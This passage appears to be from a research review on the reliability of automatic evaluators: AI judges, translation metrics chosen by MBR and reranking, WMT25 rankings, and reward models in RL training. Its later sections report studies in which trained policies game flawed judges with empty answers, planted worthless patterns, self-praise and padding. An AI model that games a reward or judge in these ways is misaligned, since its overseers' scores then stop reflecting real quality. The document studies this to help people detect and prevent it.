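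It is also hard to decide which reasons are acceptable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, usually after seeing which answer was correct, and then checked whether each judge's explanation matched. Its own spurious correctness was the lowest of any model, at 1.6 to 5.6 percent, as expected when a model is compared with its own explanations. The researchers compared its decisions with people's on 53 examples and found close agreement, but all 53 came from HelpSteer3, where Gemini had summarized human comments. On the other two benchmarks it had no human explanations to work from, so a judge with a different but valid reason could lose credit.

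### Preferences of individual users

Most of these benchmarks assume that one of two answers is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for cases where the better answer depends on who is asking, and tests whether it predicts the results of optimization. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions from users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's personal needs they gave the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

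The best evaluator tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was right at most about 76 percent of the time in any of three subject areas. The evaluators normally did not have the user's history. Adding the raw history made them less accurate, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it.

To test whether the benchmark predicts the quality of the trained model, Ma and colleagues used six reward models with best-of-16 and with PPO on a very small policy with 0.5 billion parameters. An AI judge then checked the answers against each user's list. The paper describes the benchmark as strongly correlated with these results, and it scored above 0.9 on one measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. But its Spearman correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking of six reward models would do at least this well about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter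 of the time for PPO. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but they are narrow because there were many questions, which does not make up for the small number of reward models.

Two older benchmarks of personal preferences had even lower Spearman correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. But the comparison favored the new benchmark, because the researchers tested the optimized policies on that benchmark's questions and graded them with the same lists of points they had used to write its answers.

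## Translation metrics used to choose translations

Most of the experiments so far measured true quality with another model or an answer key. Translation allows a more direct test, because professional translators can mark the errors in the translations that a metric selects. Translation teams also use metrics this way in practice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 teams in that year's contest selected translations with a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine mentioned selecting or filtering with a metric that needs no reference translation.

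### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model gives a probability to every possible next word. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable word at each step. *Beam search* keeps several of the most probable partial translations and returns the best complete one it finds. Neither uses a metric, and probability is an imperfect guide to quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) points out that translations get worse when beam search considers very many alternatives, and that the most probable output is often an empty string.

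*Quality-estimation reranking* is best-of-n with a metric that uses only the source sentence and the candidate translation. There is no reference to compare against because nobody has translated the sentence yet.

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* lets developers choose translations with metrics that need a reference. The developer samples candidate translations and uses the metric to score each one's similarity to the others, which serve as references. The developer then returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest.

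Suppose a model produces three English translations of a German sentence that means "The train leaves at three." A metric compares the wording of two sentences and deducts 20 points if their times differ. It gives the same score whichever sentence comes first. All the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at three." | – | 80 | 72 | 76 |
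| B: "The train is departing at three." | 80 | – | 68 | 74 |
| C: "The train departs at five." | 72 | 68 | – | 70 |

MBR returns A. The metric isn't given the train's departure time, but two of the three candidates have the same time, so the third loses points when compared with either of them. The average estimates how similar a candidate is to a translation drawn at random from the model, so the method works only if the model's translations are good on average.

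Because MBR compares each candidate with the others, it is less vulnerable than reranking to some of the metric's errors. A fluent sentence unrelated to the source could win under reranking if the metric overrated it, but it would seldom resemble most of the other candidates. MBR requires much more computation, however. With 128 candidates, reranking takes 128 scores and MBR takes 16,256 comparisons. Fernandes and colleagues therefore also tested a combination in which reranking discards most of the candidates and MBR chooses among the rest.

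### Warnings from 2022

MBR depends on the metric's scores reflecting the differences that matter. Without the 20-point deduction for a different time, the averages in the example would be 86 for A, 84 for B and 90 for C. MBR would then choose C, which has the wrong time, because its wording lies between that of A and B.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that translations chosen with COMET sometimes contained wrong numbers or names. They trained translation models between English and German, sampled 100 candidates per sentence for about 1,000 sentences in each direction, and used different metrics to choose among them. One German sentence said that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. Another misspelled President Tebboune's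 name as "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such cases in which most of the candidates had the correct number or name.

When translations were chosen with BLEU, 4.4 percent of all the numbers in the sources or translations were genuine mismatches, compared with 4.6 percent for chrF++, a variant of chrF. The figure was 7.2 percent with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6 percent with a 2021 version trained on detailed error annotations. The pattern was similar for names. From English into German, a measure of how well people's names matched the reference was 70 percent for beam search, 62 percent for chrF++ and 54 percent for the 2020 COMET. A second human translation reached only 78 percent, since the automatic check also counts some legitimate differences as errors.

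COMET agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did, and it had passed a test for this weakness. In the 2021 WMT metrics contest, researchers changed a number in a correct translation, and COMET mostly preferred the unaltered version. The two results are compatible because even a tiny penalty ranks two translations correctly when they differ only in a number. Among 100 candidates that differ in many ways, a slightly smoother phrase easily outweighs that penalty. A test with a single change therefore cannot show whether a metric can choose translations, because it does not measure how heavily the metric penalizes one error compared with others.

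Part of the effect could come from the unusual conditions. The candidates were random samples, which are often worse than the output of beam search, and COMET had not been designed to use another candidate as the reference. When Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the selection with real references, the gap between COMET and the older metrics shrank but did not disappear. They also retrained COMET with synthetic examples of these errors, which reduced the problem without removing it. Beam search made the fewest errors in numbers of all the automatic methods, so a set of ordinary translations would contain few examples of the weakness. The study did not ask people to rate the selected translations as a whole, and a translation with a wrong year could still be better in other respects.

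Fernandes and colleagues collected such ratings for translations from two large models that had won earlier WMT contests and two small ones trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. Annotators rated each translation from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). Each cell in the table gives the average COMET score first and the human rating second.

| Model | Beam search | Reranking with COMET-QE | MBR with COMET | Tuned reranking | Tuned reranking, then MBR |
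|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, English–German | 0.58 / 4.28 | 0.60 / 4.19 | 0.64 / 4.27 | 0.63 / 4.33 | 0.64 / 4.30 |
| Large, English–Russian | 0.54 / 3.62 | 0.62 / 3.25 | 0.62 / 3.66 | 0.64 / 3.65 | 0.67 / 3.72 |
| Small, English–German | 0.30 / 3.68 | 0.41 / 3.67 | 0.45 / 3.79 | 0.47 / 3.90 | 0.50 / 3.83 |
| Small, English–French | 0.48 / 3.92 | 0.56 / 3.63 | 0.61 / 4.05 | 0.64 / 4.05 | 0.66 / 4.09 |

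COMET-QE is the version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Reranking with it raised the COMET score in all four tests, but the human rating fell clearly in three of them and stayed about the same in the fourth. For English–Russian, expert annotators found 80 critical errors after reranking, compared with 49 after beam search.

The methods in the last two columns did much better. The tuned reranker takes a weighted sum of the scores from four reference-free metrics and the translation model's own probability, with the weights chosen to maximize COMET on other data. Combined with MBR, it cut the number of major errors for English–Russian from 239 to 134. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that selecting by metric usually improves translations, but that a metric is generally no longer reliable for ranking the resulting systems once it has been the target, with the tuned reranker as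 the exception.

### A test with 128 candidates

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used newer metrics and more human annotation to examine the problem. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence and chose among them using either a single metric, such as one from the COMET or MetricX families, or an ensemble of metrics. For six language pairs, human annotators marked the errors in the chosen translations and in those from greedy decoding.

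Selecting translations with one metric raised their automatic scores, which was inevitable for the metric used to select them, but the human annotators did not find these translations better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues call this difference between automatic scores and human judgments *metric bias* and warn that an improvement on the target metric may be reward hacking rather than better translation.

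Researchers commonly guard against this bias by selecting translations with one metric and reporting another. This proved insufficient because other neural metrics also overrated the selected translations. They probably share the selecting metric's mistakes, since they learn from much the same human ratings and build on similar language models. Similarly, overoptimization of a proxy reward model looked milder when the judge had learned from the same preference data.

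Greedy decoding is a strict baseline for methods that pick among random samples, because its output is usually better than a random sample from the same model. In the model with bell-curve noise, an evaluator with a within-sentence correlation of 0.3 would pick a translation about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average of 128 samples. If the greedy translation is also 0.8 standard deviations better than average, the selection has gained nothing over greedy decoding, which needs no metric and only one translation. The human result therefore shows that a developer who already used greedy decoding would have gained no improvement that people could see by generating 128 samples and choosing among them with a metric. It doesn't show that the metrics were useless at telling the candidates apart, or that fewer candidates would have worked better.

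Selecting with an ensemble beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. The train example shows how an ensemble can help. One metric ignores the time and ranks the candidates C, A, B, while another penalizes a wrong time and ranks them A, B, C. The average ranks are 1.5 for A, 2 for C and 2.5 for B, so the ensemble returns A. As with reward models, an ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share, but this one's success suggests that enough of its metrics' errors differ for averaging to help.

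### Why earlier studies were more favorable

Several earlier human evaluations had favored selection by a single metric. The most prominent is *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, which tested MBR with several metrics. Professional translators rated the translations chosen with BLEURT significantly higher than those from beam search, and also preferred them to those chosen with other metrics. The BLEURT translations had lower probability under the model and shared fewer words with the beam search output.

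The two studies used different target metrics. In one, BLEURT succeeded where metrics based on word overlap did not. In the other, by Fernandes and colleagues, MBR with COMET had mixed results. A positive result for one metric is therefore poor evidence about another. This is a reason to test each metric as a target, since the metrics' correlations with human ratings were not enough in either study to establish whether they would work as targets.

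The gain may also depend on the quality of the translation model. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, combining tuned reranking with MBR raised the human rating by 0.15 and 0.17 points for the small models, but by only 0.02 and 0.10 for the large ones. A better model leaves fewer errors to avoid, and the remaining differences between candidates are harder for a metric to judge. By 2024 the best models translated well enough that this could explain part of the disappointing result. The pattern probably doesn't hold for very weak models, though. Amrhein and Sennrich describe the success with BLEURT as depending on a model strong enough to produce good samples.

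The older studies also used a different baseline. They compared selection with beam search, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, so the two groups of results don't measure the same gain. No one has varied the metric, the model and the baseline separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The studies disagree less than they seem to if single metrics and combinations of metrics are considered separately. Fernandes and colleagues found that reranking with one metric failed in all four tests, that MBR with one metric clearly helped only the two small models, and that combining metrics gave the best human rating in all four tests. Kovacs and colleagues also found a benefit from combinations but not from single metrics. The main exception is the success of MBR with BLEURT, which is a single metric.

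### The 2025 contest

The 2025 WMT translation contest allows a much larger, though uncontrolled, comparison. The organizers first published an automatic ranking and later an official one based on human ratings for 16 language pairs. WMT (2025) had announced that a panel of AI judges would produce the automatic ranking, to minimize bias towards systems tuned on metrics. But the organizers averaged the scores of two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with those of three trained metrics: MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. They call the result AutoRank.

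They did not expect this to solve the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns about systems that choose translations by metric. It also notes that the trained metrics correlate strongly with one another, and that some participants had used the same judging prompt, GEMBA, as a reward model.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs. Human raters ranked it first or statistically tied for first in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs.

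The table compares the two rankings for systems whose use of metrics is documented and for two general-purpose models that the organizers added. Places are calculated from the published scores, counting only systems that people rated and excluding human translations. The table covers up to 13 language pairs. It omits Bhojpuri and Maasai because the organizers ranked systems for those languages by chrF++ alone. Egyptian Arabic is a special case.

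| System | Documented use of metrics | Language pairs | Average place, automatic | Average place, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training on metric scores | 13 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 13 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Yolu | MBR | 10 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Laniqo | MBR and quality estimation | 11 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| In2x | MBR | 2 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and quality estimation | 10 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
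| Algharb | MBR and quality estimation | 10 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | 13 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 | None reported | 13 | 10.3 | 6.2 |

Four of the six systems with documented MBR fell by between two and nine places on average from the automatic ranking to the human one. In2x fell furthest, from second to about eleventh, but only two language pairs had human ratings for it. Claude 4 rose by four places. The organizers had warned of this pattern, but choosing translations by metric doesn't always inflate a system's automatic rank. Wenyiil and Algharb both used MBR and quality estimation, and both ranked higher with human raters than with the metrics. Human raters put Algharb first for English–Chinese, where it was fourth in the automatic ranking.

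Shy-hunyuan-MT is the best-known case, but there is no record that it used reranking. The organizers' overview of the submissions lists fine-tuning, preference training and prompting for it, but not MBR or quality estimation. Kocmi and colleagues report that its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with XCOMET and a GEMBA judge based on DeepSeek V3 as the reward, and suggest this as a possible cause of its lower place in the human ranking. Their conclusion cites the system as a sign of metric bias in MBR, but on the documented evidence it is an example of bias from training on metrics.

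The individual scores help show where the bias lies. For English–Czech, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with XCOMET giving them 0.639 and 0.574. Both AI judges scored Gemini slightly higher, and so did people, by 88.7 points to 87.1. Laniqo is a more extreme case, with the second-highest XCOMET score among the systems that people rated but one of the lowest scores from each judge. People ranked it 17th of 19. The judges also had weaknesses. GPT-4.1 scored its own Czech translations about as high as Shy-hunyuan-MT's, but people rated GPT-4.1's six points lower.

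The discrepancy was much larger for Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave less than 4 points out of 100 to each of the four systems with the best automatic scores, among them Shy-hunyuan-MT, Wenyiil and Algharb. GPT-4.1, tenth in the automatic ranking, got 77. Kocmi and colleagues explain that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that quality-estimation metrics usually receive no information about the target language. Two systems with no reported use of metrics, the small AyaExpanse model and an online translation service, also scored 2 points or less, so optimization wasn't necessary for this failure. It may have made the failure more common, since a metric that can't distinguish Egyptian from Modern Standard Arabic doesn't reward using the right one.

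These comparisons can't show how much any system gained or lost by using metrics, because no team entered the same system with and without selection, and the systems differ in size, data and training. The system with the best automatic scores can only keep its place or fall in the human ranking, so Shy-hunyuan-MT would look overrated even if the automatic ranking were noisy but unbiased. It also translated well despite being optimized for metrics. Human raters ranked it first in 10 language pairs among openly released systems with at most 20 billion parameters. Its automatic scores exaggerated its lead, but training it on metrics may still have improved its translations.

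The organizers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair and used AutoRank, an automatic ranking, to choose most of these systems. A system tuned on metrics could therefore be chosen for human evaluation over a better system that was not tuned on them. The systems left out had no human ranking to correct the automatic one. For English–Ukrainian, there were 24 such systems, and their automatic ranking is the official result.

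## Judge errors that an accuracy test misses and training finds

An AI judge can grade almost every ordinary answer correctly and still accept answers that make no attempt at the task, such as a stray symbol or a bare assertion that the answer is right. An accuracy test contains few such answers because language models seldom write them. But if the judge rewards them, training a model on its scores can make them common. They are a real example of the rare flaw in the earlier calculation, which barely lowered the correlation but ruined best-of-1,000 selection.

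*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small language model and found only 19 that matched any of 14 known patterns of worthless answer. At that rate, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would miss all 14 patterns about nine times in ten. One of the paper's judges was 97.9 percent accurate on 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, yet it accepted each of two worthless patterns on more than 60 percent of problems.

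Larger judges can have the same weakness. In one of the 58 studies of faulty rewards reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers of this kind 67 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15 percent of the time. Newer models vary. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen judges from 2026. One accepted one pattern on 85 percent of problems, while the other didn't accept any pattern on more than 2 percent.

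### Random and systematic errors

How much harm an error does in training depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers with probability *a* and rejects right ones with probability *b*, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so being right is worth

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, *J* is 0.7, so training still favors right answers, but more weakly than with a perfect judge. Suppose the same judge accepts one worthless pattern 60 percent of the time. On hard problems that the policy solves one time in ten, a real attempt gets an average reward of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The worthless pattern gets 0.6, so training favors it.

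Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But the tolerance depends on the model, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer, and added random or systematic errors to a correct checker. Random errors mostly slowed training without changing the final accuracy. For systematic errors, they made the checker accept every answer that contained a certain word. With one word, the policy learned to imitate program code and make up the code's output, and its final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6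 percent after training with the correct checker. With another word, which the policy could put in front of its normal working, accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers that contain the word. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong, and the usual rescaling turns their true rewards into +1 and −1. If the word appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, the average rescaled reward of the answers containing it is −1/3. They call this average the *conditional advantage*. Rewarding a pattern that was common at the start destroyed the policy's ability when the pattern's conditional advantage was negative, and usually led to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns tended to die out before doing harm if their conditional advantage was negative, but could spread together with right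 answers if it was positive.

A checker with fewer errors can produce a worse policy. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value on either side, and accuracy plateaued during training. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of these errors, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side. The results got worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The one-sided checker would have scored higher on any measure of checker accuracy taken at the start of training.

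### Which error a policy exploits first

A judge may accept several worthless patterns, and a developer wants to know which to fix first. A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, times the share of those that the judge accepts. Each of their training steps uses 256 answers, so 256 times the exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers that follow the pattern per step at the start of training.

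The table shows two of their runs, both with the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's acceptance rate | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

For pattern A, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. In run 1 the policy exploited A first, although the judge accepted B more readily. In run 2 the policy exploited B first, although it had initially produced C more often.

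The main experiment consisted of 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced the patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They replaced some of the model's correct answers with worthless ones that followed the patterns, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each of the 14 patterns made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares, so that a pattern was common in one version and rare in another while the judge's acceptance rate stayed the same. In three control runs they planted nothing.

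They recorded every exposure before training began. They then trained for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward, while a separate program, not used in the reward, checked which answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong outputs that followed it and won the judge's approval had risen, as a share of all outputs, by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

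In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs, and it was the one the policy initially produced most often in only 2. Six further runs, including the two in the table, used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower initial production rate than the other, and the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs.

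The acceptance rate did much better at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4 percent of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7 percent. Ranking less accurate judges as riskier gave the right order in only 37.9 percent, worse than guessing. Accuracy therefore did not help predict exploitation in these runs, though four judges are too few to show that higher accuracy is harmful.

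A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Developers fine-tuned one judge to check answers, which raised its accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the two patterns mentioned earlier on 63 and 61 percent of problems, whereas the original accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. A third judge had an even higher accuracy, 0.985, without this weakness. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it.

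All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, measures an answer's advantage over its group in units of the spread of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is 2.47, but if it accepts five, each gets 0.72. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, and it then has a large effect on the policy. On easy problems the judges accepted more than 60 percent of answers, so a pattern with a 30 percent acceptance rate would receive less reward than an ordinary attempt.

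Blocking the most dangerous pattern delayed exploitation only briefly. In two repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The starting exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

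In the main runs, planted worthless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which limits what the experiment can show about ordinary training. The three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps because worthless answers were too rare without planting. At their natural rate of 19 in 174,760, even a judge that accepted every one would reward only about 8 in 300 steps, while the patterns that policies exploited had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might find patterns outside the 14 that the researchers looked for.

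Policies can also find a judge's errors when nobody has planted any. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. In another study, 94 percent of a policy's outputs turned into the same empty opening phrase.

### Rubrics and the errors they leave open

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first and last, the reward is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Policies trained on such a reward rarely end up producing only empty symbols, but they can learn to produce features that the judge overrates.

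When reward rises during training, it is usually hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the judge's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds a known bias so that its effect can be seen. One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and another detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The training reward was the rubric score plus 0.5 whenever the feature was present. While few answers have the feature, the biased reward is almost identical to the rubric score alone, so a test on ordinary answers would show little difference.

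They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following and medical prompts, testing bonuses for four different features with each type of prompt. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the training reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. On a separate test of instruction-following, the policy improved from 31.7 to 33.3 when trained without a bonus but dropped to between 23.7 and 27.3 when it exploited one. Another benchmark, graded by a different AI model, failed to show the damage in one case, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

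The time to exploitation varied widely. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

| Feature with a bonus | Prompts | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
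| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Tone | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread sooner, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare patterns can become more common along with right answers. The evidence is limited, since it comes from six settings with one small policy, and the bonus was large. The "clean" score also came from an AI judge, so it may be biased too.

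Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural errors. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers by the same rubrics. Only the judge differed, so any gap between the two scores was due to the training judge, not the rubric.

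With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. To measure the gap, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected. This share grew from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

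These percentages are much higher than the judge's ordinary error rate. On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of criteria. Part of the difference would arise without exploitation, because random changes in the judge's verdicts keep producing new credits, and these make up a larger share once real improvement stops. But random changes would also remove credits, so they can't explain why the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off.

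The weak judge's mistakes were ordinary. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer did not make, or accepted a related topic in place of the required statement. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. A judge with these habits still gives the right verdict when an answer contains everything required. Like spurious correctness, the habits therefore reduce accuracy only slightly until training makes incomplete answers common.

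The two judges differed only slightly in their agreement with human experts. On a 100-point scale that gives "pass" and "fail" verdicts equal weight, the weak judge scored 76.3 on medical answers, the strong one 80.2 and the panel's joint verdict 80.5. A developer could easily accept a score 4 points lower for a cheaper judge. The gap in agreement with the panel was larger, with 83 percent for the weak judge and 92 percent for the strong one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81 percent or less made the policy worse than at the start, while those with 92 percent or more improved it. Accuracy can help rule out poor judges, but Lyu and colleagues' example shows that even 98 percent doesn't guarantee safety.

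Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric itself by having the same panel judge answers with and without it. The panel compared the original model with the policy trained on medical questions using the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

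The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain. In the researchers' sample, these criteria had 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content had 8.6 percent. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly. Answers became 2.8 times as long. Even a judge that applied the rubric correctly could not fix this, because the rubric is incomplete.

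The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. Without the rubric, the panel's prompt included instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These instructions favor the original model's shorter answers, though they are also a reasonable standard for medical advice. Each setting had only one training run. The human experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so no one compared the panel's judgments of the optimized answers with human judgments.

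### When agreement survives training

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did make this comparison with people, and agreement did not get worse. They trained language models to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the known correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. People labeled 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The researchers also tested five other judges on these answers.

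| Judge | Agreement with people before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, used in training | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% |

Agreement rose for four judges, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The rise from 89 to 95 percent could easily be chance with samples this small. More importantly, no judge accepted an answer that people had rejected, so all the mistakes were rejections of correct answers. But only 36 of the labeled answers from after training were wrong, so the true rate of false acceptance could still have been as high as about 8 percent.

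A policy earns no reward for triggering false rejections, but it can learn to avoid them and earn more. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English. One policy learned to answer in Chinese, after which its accuracy improved. In the factual task, a policy may also have learned to phrase answers in ways the judge recognizes, which would raise agreement. An answer consisting of a single name or phrase also leaves little room for the padding that rubric judges rewarded.

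Even false acceptances can be harmless if training does not make them more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by 0.2, and that they did not grow over 800 steps.

Giving the judge the correct answer is not enough protection, because the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment also had it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted worthless answers 67 percent of the time in the test that Gupta and Joshi cite, though that test used different instructions and questions. The policies in the factual task probably produced such answers too rarely to learn from them. A policy that produced them more often from the start might have learned to exploit the same judge.

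## When human ratings are themselves in doubt

An evaluator's score can be wrong because it departs from the human ratings or because the ratings depart from quality. If *S* is the score, *H* the human rating and *Q* the true quality, then

*S* − *Q* = (*S* − *H*) + (*H* − *Q*)

A correlation between *S* and *H* gives no information about *H* − *Q*. As an example with invented numbers, suppose raters reward confidence and an evaluator has learned to reproduce their ratings exactly.

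| Answer | Correct? | Human rating | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, confident | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| B, confident | No | 70 | 70 |
| C, hesitant | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| D, hesitant | No | 20 | 20 |

The evaluator's correlation with the raters is 1, and the ratings are of some use, since their correlation with correctness is 0.59. But on a hard question the policy may never produce an answer like A. Best-of-n then returns B, which is wrong, and discards the correct answer, C. If the developer asks the same raters to check the result, they give B a rating of 70, which is higher than they would have given C.

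When both correlations are imperfect, the evaluator's correlation with quality can lie anywhere in the range

*r*_SH *r*_HQ ± √((1 − *r*_SH²)(1 − *r*_HQ²))

If an evaluator correlates at 0.8 with human raters, and the raters correlate at 0.6 with quality, the evaluator's correlation with quality could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, so it may be useless or much better than the raters.

Raters overlook errors in confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers also marked a subset of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with the models' usual tone,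 although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

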